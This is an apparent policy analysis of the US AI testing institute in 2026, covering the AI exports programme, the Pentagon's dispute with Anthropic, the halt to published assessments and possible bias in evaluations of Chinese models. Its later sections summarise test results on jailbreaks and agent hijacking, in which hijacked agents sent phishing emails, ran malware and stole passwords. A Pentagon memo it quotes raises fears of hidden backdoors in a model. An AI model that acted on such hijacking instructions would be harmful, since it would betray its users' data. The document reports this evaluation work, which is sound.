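A consortium that passes this review goes on what the U.S. Department of Commerce calls a "menu" that government representatives will offer to foreign buyers. American officials may introduce its members to foreign ministers and argue for its bids. The consortium may also get priority when it applies for export licences or federal finance. The government guarantees none of these benefits. Before the details were settled, Axios' *How Trump's planned AI exports program works* (2025) reported that accepted companies would get federal loans and government investment, which is more than the department eventually promised. But the application form lets a consortium ask for an equity investment, so the government could become a part-owner as well as a promoter.

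The term "national champion" has caused some confusion because press reports apply it to American companies, while the programme's official documents apply it to foreign ones. *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI 'national champions'* (Stan, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report of 15 November 2026 that the administration would name more than two dozen national champions, including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft* adds that the chosen companies could receive the same kinds of help. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a National Champions Initiative that adds a partner country's leading AI companies to the American package for that country.

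On 16 November the Commerce Department selected 33 consortia from 78 applications for what it now called the American SI Exports Program, with SI standing for "Super Intelligence". The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* counts 19 lead companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, several of which lead more than one consortium. Salesforce is also on the list, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026).

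It is unclear from these accounts whether OpenAI and Anthropic are members. ITHome's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, a Chinese report on the announcement, treats the Journal's list of champions as a separate plan still to come. More likely the two are the same plan, since the department, the week and the benefits all match. Frontier developers probably take part in some form, because every package must include AI models and the company that provides the largest share of those models by value must join the consortium.

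### When the tester's department is also selling

The Commerce Department now promotes American AI to foreign governments, decides on export licences for advanced chips, and houses the institute that tests the models. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes a new centre intended as the main national gateway for AI exports, while the US institute is part of NIST. The different offices doing this work all answer to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who also chooses the packages. An inspection body in this position could hardly meet the Type A standard, and the overlap is one reason for proposals to move the institute elsewhere.

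For a relying state, the US government's promotion of American models abroad is a more serious tie than the Pentagon's purchases. The US government suffers if a model it has bought fails, but when it promotes one abroad, the foreign customer bears most of the risk and the American side gets the sale. The relying state may be that customer, basing its decision partly on what the seller's government says about the model.

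Suppose a health ministry in Kenya is choosing between an American package and a Chinese one. It wants to know whether outsiders can get past the American model's safeguards and extract patients' records, but it can't run the test, so it looks for a result from the US institute. If the institute has found a serious weakness, publishing it could lose the sale, perhaps to a Chinese competitor, and a central purpose of the programme is to defeat such competitors. An adverse finding about a chatbot the Pentagon uses would cause embarrassment at home but would not hand a contract to a foreign rival in the same way.

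The buyer could also mistake selection for a safety test. The International Trade Administration calls its menu "vetted", and its criteria are compliance with the programme's rules, the goals of the executive order, national security and cybersecurity. Dangerous-capability evaluation results might come up under national security, but the criteria do not require them. The department consults the State, War and Energy Departments and the White House science office, and does not mention the US institute. But it mentions cybersecurity standards that NIST wrote, so a foreign official could easily assume that NIST's testers had examined the models.

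The licensing power could make a foreign government reluctant to question the seller. ITHome reports that the Commerce Department extended licence requirements for advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil on the day it announced the consortia. Selected consortia get priority in licence reviews, so an American package may be the quickest way for a ministry in one of these countries to obtain chips, whatever it thinks of the model. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that advises on making the programme succeed, warns in *America's AI Exports Program* that some importers may see such long-term partnerships as coercive. Countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria have good reasons to keep dealing with both Washington and Beijing.

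The department has already had to weigh sales against security in the chip trade. Since January 2026 it has been able to license sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers, on condition that the US government receives 25% of the revenue. Nvidia booked $2.4 billion from these sales in the three months to October. If the condition applied to all of it, the government's share would be $600 million, or 60 times the US institute's annual budget. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports a House committee's finding that more than 30% of the approved chips were for companies on a Pentagon list of firms linked to the Chinese military, although some of those companies were not on the list when the department approved the sales.

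According to the same records, the department approved far fewer chips than companies had requested. Alibaba, for example, asked for about 950,000 and received permission for 75,000. Officials who cared only about revenue would have approved more. The chip sales show that the department will accept a security risk that worries another part of the government when exports are at stake, but they don't show that it would interfere with a test.

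A government that exports AI also has reasons to want honest tests. If an American package turned out to have a flaw that the US government had known about, foreign governments would stop trusting the packages on offer, and American companies would lose later sales. A government that expects to sell AI for decades might well prefer to find and fix weaknesses early. But, like the developers, it has more reason to want thorough private testing than to want the results published before the contract is signed.

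The programme is probably too new to have influenced many tests. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), by the Berlin think tank GPPi, found in August that it was still in its inception phase a year after its announcement. The pressure is likely to grow as the consortia begin to negotiate. From 30 November, companies can also apply to form a group around a single foreign deal, and need to supply only the parts it requires. An adverse finding could then threaten a specific contract with a named government, and the officials responsible for winning it would work in the same department as the testers.

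## How did political disputes reach the US institute in 2026?

The US institute survived the threat of cuts in 2025, but in 2026 it lost two directors and stopped publishing its assessments of AI models. The trouble began with a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Court records document that dispute in detail, but accounts of what followed at the institute rely much more on officials who spoke to journalists anonymously, so the table separates the two kinds of evidence.

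| 2026 | Event | On record | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–March | The Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Directives, a memo and court rulings | Little of importance |
| April | Collin Burns leaves days after becoming director | The Commerce Department chose Chris Fall instead | The White House removed Burns because he had worked at Anthropic |
| May | An announcement of new testing agreements disappears | The announcement is no longer online | White House officials ordered its removal |
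| June | The institute stops publishing assessments | No assessments have appeared since | The national cyber director and others gave the order |
| June–July | The government restricts Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 | The Commerce Department imposed export controls on the two Anthropic models | The institute had little say |
| July | Fall resigns | The department confirmed it | None on his reasons |
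| August | Congress asks why the reports stopped | Reported by the Associated Press | None |
| November | Staff are said to report to a White House office | The White House did not answer specific questions | Two former officials describe the arrangement |

### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI kills without human supervision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the Pentagon used the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

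In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that a new deployment would require terms permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on the control of lethal weapons and on surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control such weapons, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. The Pentagon held that the law and the elected government should decide what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier should have no veto. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

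On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to the military. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential to the military and use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires.

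Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March.

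Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, gave its reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". He also complained that the company had become hostile in the press and had questioned the use of its technology in an operation.

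Testers can look for hidden biases. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers already evaluated each new Claude model before using it, and the court found nothing in the record to explain why those tests would miss such flaws. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The designation was a judgement about the supplier, though a foreign official who read in March that the US government considered Anthropic a security risk might have assumed that testers had found something wrong with Claude.

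The ban quickly reached the Commerce Department, which houses the US institute. Several of the department's offices removed Anthropic's products from their systems in early March. GSA had already suspended the products from USAi, its platform for trying out AI models, and the institute agreed to support that platform later in the month. FedScoop reports that GSA was also drafting a contract clause requiring suppliers to accept use for "any lawful Government purpose". A developer whose terms ruled out some lawful uses could therefore fail to qualify, however well its model did in the tests.

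Anthropic told the court that the designation could cost it several billion dollars of its 2026 revenue, at least ten times the $200 million ceiling of its Pentagon award. More than 100 business customers had contacted the company with doubts about the consequences of dealing with it. Anthropic had an interest in a high estimate, since a large loss helped its case. Still, the estimate qualifies the earlier conclusion that developers depend little on government money, because a government that buys little from a developer can do it serious harm by deterring other customers.

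### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. Axios' *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon's ban on Anthropic* (2026) reports that her ruling rejected the "Orwellian notion" that disagreeing with the government could make an American company a potential saboteur. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) still allowed the Pentagon to change suppliers by lawful means.

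Lin issued her full ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied the company a hearing beforehand and had gone beyond the law it cited. As part of her evidence, she cited an email about a draft contract that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal determination: "I think we are very close here." By April, officials were also discussing with Anthropic how the government could use Mythos. Lin thought neither was consistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

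The appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon in the parallel case. In April it declined to suspend the other designation, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* attributes the different outcomes to the two laws' wording. The law in the California case concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The Washington majority held that Anthropic did this when it trained Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that the law required no bad motive. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says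 Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" and "no quarrel" with the conclusions of the California case.

Supporters of the Pentagon make a similar practical argument. Thayer (2026) objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of an essential AI system keeps control over its lawful military uses. Whatever the supplier's motives, a commander who cannot predict when a model will refuse an order has a real problem.

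The Washington ruling could also complicate the institutes' work. They help developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and models that refuse reliably do well in safeguard tests. Under the majority's reading, the same kind of training can make a developer a supply-chain risk if the Pentagon considers the refused tasks authorised and necessary. One part of the American government could therefore exclude a model for a tendency to refuse that another part had helped to strengthen.

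The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but does not bar the rest of the government from using it. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case*.

### A director for four days

The dispute apparently reached the institute in April, when Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, became its director and left within days.

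The Commerce Department described this as an ordinary change of plan. An official told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that the department was grateful to Burns but had decided to go in a different direction. By this account, Burns was still "in the onboarding process" when the department selected Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

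Unnamed officials gave the press a different account. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that the White House abruptly asked Burns to resign and that some officials blamed its feud with Anthropic. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising Burns had worked for Anthropic. Transformer says the removal came four days into his tenure. These reports agree on the main point, though they may share sources.

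The reported objection to Burns was only to his time at Anthropic. He had also worked at OpenAI, whose models the institute tests too, but no objection to that was reported. This fits a political quarrel better than concern about conflicts of interest. Such concern would have been a legitimate reason to object, since a director who has recently worked for a developer may favour former colleagues. When Britain faced a real conflict over Ian Hogarth's shares in Anthropic, it had him sell them and kept him as chair.

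If the anonymous accounts are right, Fall and his staff had good reason to remember that the White House could end a director's tenure within a week over a dispute the institute had no part in.

### The missing announcement and the halt to publication

The May announcement of testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI disappeared from the institute's website, and the Commerce Department did not explain why. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials wanted it taken down while they completed an executive order on AI. That reason is plausible and fairly innocent, since the order would deal with the same subject. The removal does not show that the agreements had ended. The feud with Anthropic does not explain it either, because the announcement concerned other companies.

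Trump signed the order in early June. It called for a voluntary system for developers to give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before wider release. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* notes that an earlier draft had reportedly allowed 90 days.

The following week the Journal reported that officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the institute to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the executive order into effect. The report relied on unnamed sources, but the Associated Press later found, in a November article carried by ABC News, that the institute had stopped publishing its research. By then the pause had lasted five months.

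The main reported reason for stopping the reports was national security. Officials increasingly feared that people could use models like Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a detailed account of what a model can do might help such people. But this concern is a better reason to remove dangerous passages than to stop every report. The UK institute had published Mythos's scores in April, within a week of Anthropic's announcement, so it evidently thought the scores were safe to publish.

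The halt also had a bureaucratic side. Some officials told the Journal that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over model evaluation. Others were annoyed that the executive order seemed to give a new group work that the institute was already doing. A national-security memo that the White House published the same week as the order lends these accounts some support. Its section on AI threats mentions security officials but not the institute. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, replied on the record that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was protecting the American people while promoting innovation.

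No one in these accounts connects the halt with a particular test result. The halt also does not look like a favour to the industry, because OpenAI was urging officials to preserve the institute's powers, and the Journal's analysts thought developers might worry more about security agencies, which could slow their releases. Some of the president's allies in Congress wanted more research too. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, argued that high-quality work by the institute strengthens American competition in AI. He sent copies to the treasury and commerce secretaries and the White House chief of staff.

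The clearest threat in this case was undue influence from inside the government. Officials outside the institute could reportedly decide whether there would be a report.

### Who decided on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6?

In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) attributes the controls to concern about the models' offensive cyber capabilities. The institute tests such capabilities and is part of the department, so a foreign reader could reasonably suppose that the institute's results led to the decision.

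Transformer's account, by contrast, suggests that the findings of Fall's office had little effect. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the technical capabilities, and his office seems to have tested one model a few days before it went offline. But the decision came out of a struggle among people with influence over the president, including the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, the investor and former White House AI adviser David Sacks, and several business leaders. Howard Lutnick, whose department formally imposed the controls, seems to have had less influence. Transformer also cites a Politico list of seven officials who took part in the White House's first discussions of its response, none of whom worked at the institute. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.

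Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) gives a similar account from mid-June. Wiles did not usually handle AI policy day to day, but she took up Bessent's worries about what Mythos could do to the financial sector and helped reopen communication with Anthropic. Cairncross was holding his own technical meetings and had clashed with Bessent.

According to Transformer, Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. The department lifted the controls within weeks. If a test result had driven the original decision, a second test would naturally have led to the reversal, perhaps by showing that Anthropic had improved its safeguards. Such a test may have taken place, but the published accounts attribute the change to the people who argued for it.

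The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 followed a similar course. The White House asked the company to limit it to government-approved partners, then allowed a wider release. Transformer describes the institute as peripheral to both steps.

Officials probably made little use of the institute's findings on any of the three models, though this conclusion relies heavily on unnamed sources and on one publication, which hedges it. Test results may still have reached the decision-makers indirectly. Officials worried about hacking must have got their idea of the models' abilities from somewhere, and the UK institute's results for the earlier Mythos Preview had been public since April. But even officials who knew a model was dangerous still had to decide whether to block it, for how long and for whom.

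States that rely on the US institute should therefore not treat an American export control on a model as evidence that testing found a problem, or the control's removal as a sign that the model passed a test. Either decision may depend more on which official prevailed at the time than on test results.

It is also unclear whether hostility to Anthropic affected the decision. Anthropic faced legally binding controls while OpenAI received a request, which could reflect either a grudge or a real difference in what the models could do. The restriction on GPT-5.6 shows at least that officials sought restrictions on more than just a company they disliked. A published comparison of the models would have helped outsiders judge, but the institute was no longer publishing.

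### A second resignation and a line to the White House

Fall resigned in July after about three months. The administration did not say why, according to NDTV. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a Commerce Department statement that Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's head on 30 June, would also serve as the institute's acting director. The department expected to announce a permanent director in the coming weeks, but the post was still vacant in November.

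The institute was also losing influence. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* notes that the White House had announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, without naming the institute among the agencies developing it. Because this work is close to the institute's own field, the omission could understandably make a director feel sidelined, but there is no evidence that Fall felt this way.

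In August, according to the Associated Press, Congress started asking why the public reports had stopped. They had not resumed three months later.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the force answers directly to him and Wiles. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it, and its other leaders include Emil Michael, who wrote the memo against Anthropic.

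The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute and instead referred to the new Force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers.

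It is unclear whether the office is part of the Force. If it is, the people testing Claude report to a group whose leaders include the official who called its developer hostile. Because the reporting line is informal, it may also lack the written rules that would normally set out who may see a draft and who may change it. Staff may then have to guess how much weight to give a suggestion from the White House.

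### Hostility as a source of bias

The Anthropic dispute shows that a government's ties to an AI company can also give it a reason to be harsh, although most worries about such ties are that a customer or shareholder will go easy on a company it needs. For two years the Pentagon had praised Claude and given Anthropic a high security clearance. It then tried to cut the company off from every military contractor within days of a failed negotiation.

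The pressure could also change direction quickly. An American tester who wanted to please the administration had reason to find fault with Claude in March. By late June the same tester might have had reason to be lenient with Anthropic, because two of the most powerful people in the administration wanted its models available again. A foreign reader trying to correct for bias would need to know how the administration and Anthropic were getting along in the week of the test.

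There is much less evidence that hostility reached the institute's work. The removal of Burns is the only event there that anyone has linked to the feud, and the link depends on unnamed officials. The institute seems to have kept testing Anthropic's models. After the ban, Anthropic still briefed senior officials at several agencies before it released Mythos Preview to anyone outside the company. The halt to publication applied to every developer, so it could not single out Anthropic for bad publicity, and it would also have kept back any harsh report the institute might have written about the company.

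### Control over people and publication

The events of 2026 also suggest that power over a tester's leadership and publications can matter more than any contract. Anthropic lost its Pentagon work in the spring, and the institute apparently still tested its model in June. The instruction to stop publishing involved no purchase, ownership stake or interference with a test, but it cut off every foreign government from the institute's new findings about every developer.

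The instruction was easy to give because the institute, unlike the Pentagon's test office, has no legal duty to report its findings.

One objection is that the contract dispute caused at least some of the trouble. If the White House removed Burns because of Anthropic, then a purchase did affect the institute, but only because the White House could choose its director. If a board or a fixed term had protected that post, Anthropic might have lost its contracts without any effect on the testers. The publication halt supports the argument more strongly, since security worries and competition between offices were enough to cause it and purchasing seems to have had little to do with it.

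National security may well have justified keeping some results private, and officials who withheld them for that reason were not favouring any developer. But a state that relies on the institute's testing does not see the withheld results, so it cannot tell whether they were kept private for security or to protect a developer.

### Could closeness to the White House help?

Some people told the Associated Press that bringing the institute closer to Trump could give it more prominence and perhaps more money. The decisions on Mythos and Fable support their argument. The institute's main problem that month was that powerful people could ignore it, and even good testing does little for safety if it is ignored. If Fall had reported to Wiles, she might have had his team's results when officials decided what to do.

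In Transformer's view, the UK institute has more influence across government than its American counterpart, because its work feeds into regulation and it collaborates with the National Cyber Security Centre. In July Transformer also reported that the US institute was expected to play a "crucial" part in the administration's voluntary standards for AI models.

The promised benefits had not appeared by November, when the institute's annual allocation was still $10 million. More money could also come from Congress, where the House science committee worked in late June on a bill that would raise the institute's funding to $20 million.

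The British comparison also leaves out that the UK institute still publishes, despite being close to ministers. An American institute that reported only to the White House could gain influence in Washington but become less useful to everyone else, including foreign health ministries, which could not read its briefings.

### Has anyone changed a result?

There is still no public evidence that anyone altered a test result at the US institute. Critics told the Associated Press they feared that future findings "could be altered or muted" to please the technology industry. Two people familiar with the institute told Transformer that it was continuing to test and study frontier models as it had since the Biden administration.

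Officials have muted the institute, as critics feared, by stopping its reports, though apparently not to please the industry. The critics' other fear, that findings would be altered, has become much harder to rule out. Before June 2026, outsiders could compare the institute's published findings with those of the UK institute and the developers. If someone softened a finding after that, the evidence would be in a document that only the government, and perhaps the developer, has seen.

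## Do the published evaluations favour home developers?

If someone inside either institute had softened a test result, outsiders would probably never see the earlier draft, but they can examine what the institutes have published. Several choices in the American reports favour American models, though most of the measurements look sound and the later reports are fairer than the earliest one. The choice of which companies get a report at all is more obviously unbalanced.

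### Whose models get a public report?

The US institute appears to have published only two reports devoted to American models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. It produced both with the UK institute in late 2024. Since June 2025, when the Trump administration renamed it, the institute has published at least five reports on Chinese models and apparently none on American ones.

Two of the five came out in July 2026, a month after the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the institute to stop publishing. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared on 17 July, and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed on 23 July. The halt was therefore not complete. It is unclear whether officials made an exception for Chinese models or briefly relaxed the order. Either way, foreign governments still received some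 new findings about Chinese models that summer, but saw results for American models only where the institute used them for comparison.

| Chinese model and date of report | American models compared | Tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (September 2025) | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | 19 benchmarks, covering ability, cost, security and political content | Behind in all areas tested |
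| Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Eight ability tests; political questions in four languages | Best Chinese model so far, but behind in hacking and programming |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | Nine ability tests; cost | About eight months behind, but often cheaper |
| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, several versions of Opus | Nine ability tests; hijacking; safeguards | Level with an American model from December 2025; mixed results on safeguards |
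| Kimi K3 (July 2026, with the UK institute) | The "most cyber-capable" US models | Writing exploits; simulated network attack | Well behind in hacking; safeguards did not stop it from helping |

This imbalance has innocent explanations. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump told the institute to publish evaluations of Chinese models, so politicians chose the subject openly. The institute can also get Chinese models more easily. All five reports deal with open-weight models, which it can download without asking, whereas American developers lend their best models voluntarily and probably expect some confidentiality. But a state that relies on the institute's evaluations still learns about the weaknesses of Chinese models from a government, and about those of American models largely from the companies that sell them.

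### The DeepSeek report

The institute's first report on Chinese models is the one critics have attacked most. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the release that announced it, reports that the best American model solved over 20% more programming and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best. It also reports that when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

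The institute also tested agent hijacking. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions as those built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

The release presents these findings as a national victory. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", said that "American AI dominates" and described reliance on foreign AI as "dangerous and shortsighted". That warning would also apply to a health ministry in Kenya that relies on American AI. The 2024 report on Claude was also damaging, but it drew no conclusion about the country where the model was made.

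The cost comparison depended heavily on which American model the institute chose. The institute found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance on 13 tests. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5 mini, the smaller and cheaper version of GPT-5. Comparing the cost of completing a task is reasonable, because a model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it needs many tokens. But the result only shows that a buyer could find one cheaper American model, which doesn't mean American models cost less in general.

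Lambert and Brand (2025), in *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, made the most technical criticism. They write Interconnects, a newsletter about open models. They found that the institute's scores for DeepSeek on several knowledge tests were close to the company's own, but that the institute's score on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, was far too low. They blamed a weak harness, the software through which a model reads files and runs commands. They also objected that a chart of downloads put OpenAI first by including very old models such as GPT-2.

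The institute does not seem to have replied directly to Lambert and Brand, but a note in its 2026 reports partly answers the point about programming. In it, the institute acknowledges that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other testers' and suggests that the harness, the instructions and the token budget are the likely causes. These would also lower the American models' scores. A poor harness can still hurt one model more than another, but Lambert and Brand do not estimate how much the harness changed the gap between DeepSeek and its American rivals.

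Eric Hartford, a harsher critic, calls the report a "political hit piece" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He too has a stake in the argument, because he makes "uncensored" models that refuse fewer requests. He complains that the institute left out American and European open models such as Llama and Mistral, which may also be easy to jailbreak. This is only partly fair, since the institute did test gpt-oss, an American open-weight model. However, the release gives one jailbreaking figure for all the American models, so a reader cannot tell how gpt-oss did.

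Hartford also objects to private tests, which outsiders cannot repeat. He does not mention that keeping tests private prevents developers from training their models on the answers. He is right that a downloaded model does not send its user's data to China, but this does not address the hijacking result, because a hijacked agent on a ministry's own server could still email the ministry's passwords to a criminal.

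### Was the political test one-sided?

Hartford's best point is that the institute did not test American models for American bias. According to iHLS, the DeepSeek report used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics. The institute found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

The finding itself is probably right. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a separate test of 100 questions, in ten categories, on subjects sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed from those of the comparison models in every category. They did not differ significantly on a second set of questions about other issues, which suggests that R1 is unusual mainly on Chinese subjects.

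The same experiment shows why a single figure can mislead. A version of R1 hosted by Amazon did not show the political difference, so a user's experience may depend on who runs the model. The researchers add that most of their comparison models came from Western developers and that other choices could have changed the results.

The US institute measured every model against one government's views. A balanced test would also have included questions in which American officials have a stake, such as those about American wars or surveillance programmes. An American model might have done well on these questions, but nobody can tell from the report. A slant towards either government matters to a ministry in Brazil or Indonesia.

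The one-sidedness came from the institute's instructions. Khanna (2026) points out in a letter to Lutnick that the Action Plan asked for tests of "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". The testers could follow that instruction honestly and still give foreign readers an incomplete picture.

### Did the later reports become fairer?

CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking described the Chinese model less generously than its results warranted. CAISI called it "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematical tasks. But Kimi scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skill, compared with 36.7% for DeepSeek V3.1. The summary also does not mention that Kimi scored 93.1% on one mathematics test, ahead of GPT-5 and every other model in the comparison.

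The political findings were more balanced. In Chinese, Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English, and the institute described the model as relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. The results in those languages are useful to a foreign buyer, and a tester determined to discredit the model could have left them out.

The May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro caused a different dispute, about how to combine many tests into one number. In CAISI's (2026) method, each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that a model solves a task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so a model has an even chance when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI estimated these values from all the results and converted ability to a scale on which 400 points mean a tenfold increase in the odds of success.

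V4 Pro scored 800 points, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The formula predicts that Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time, and GPT-5.5 about 93%, on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. The institute concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. In DeepSeek's own results, it matched models that were only about two months old.

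Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, attribute the large gap to three tests on which V4 Pro did badly. The first was a hacking test that the institute ran only in part, estimating the rest of the score. The second was PortBench, a private programming test. The third was ARC-AGI-2, an abstract-reasoning test that was scored differently from the public leaderboard.

The institute's weighting put half of V4 Pro's overall result on the three disputed tests. The institute weighted five subjects equally, and the tests within each subject equally. It ran V4 Pro on only one hacking test and one abstract reasoning test, so each counted for a fifth of the result, while PortBench counted for a tenth. V4 Pro scored higher than Opus 4.6 on four of the other six tests.

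The institute has a good answer to part of this criticism. It chose its tests before seeing the results, so it did not pick those that made DeepSeek look bad. The six remaining tests are also poor at separating strong models. On the three mathematics tests, for example, every model compared scored at least 90%. A private test that no developer has trained on may well be better evidence than another public one.

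Independent measurements still suggest that eight months is at the high end. Brand and Lambert cite an index from the research organisation Epoch AI, on which the gap between open and closed models has stayed at roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek R1. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objects that the institute's chart shows the gap widening, while an index from the company Artificial Analysis shows it fairly steady. Nobody in this dispute claims that V4 Pro had caught up, and Lambert thinks closed models are further ahead than Brand does.

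In the same report, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests than GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that met the institute's criteria for a cost comparison. An institute that wanted to promote American products could have left this result out, especially since its 2025 release had listed cost among DeepSeek's weaknesses.

The GLM-5.2 report is the fairest of the five. It describes the model as probably the best open-weight model at its release. It rates the model's overall abilities as similar to GPT-5.2's from six months earlier, and its hacking skills as similar to Opus 4.6's from about four months earlier. None of 31 publicly available attacks hijacked the model. For the mathematics tests, testers used a special prompt from Z.ai, the model's developer, because scores were 5–10% lower without it.

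One choice in that report did favour the American models. For the safeguard tests, the institute used the American models as the public receives them, with any filters their developers had added. It ran the Chinese models from downloaded files, without such filters. This is the right comparison for a ministry that plans to run GLM-5.2 on its own computers, but it may be unfair to Z.ai's online service, which the institute says it did not test. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models, but the figures do not show how much of the difference came from the filters.

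### The missing political results

None of the three reports that the institute published in 2026 covers political content. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked in August why the institute had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship. He linked this to the turmoil at the institute that summer, but the V4 Pro report had already left the subject out in May, before the order to stop publishing.

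The omission helped Chinese developers, who had done badly on these questions, so it is hard to explain as simple favouritism towards American companies. The institute may have wanted to concentrate on hacking, or officials may have had diplomatic reasons. Without an explanation, readers cannot tell whether the newer models are less censored or the institute has stopped asking the questions or reporting the answers.

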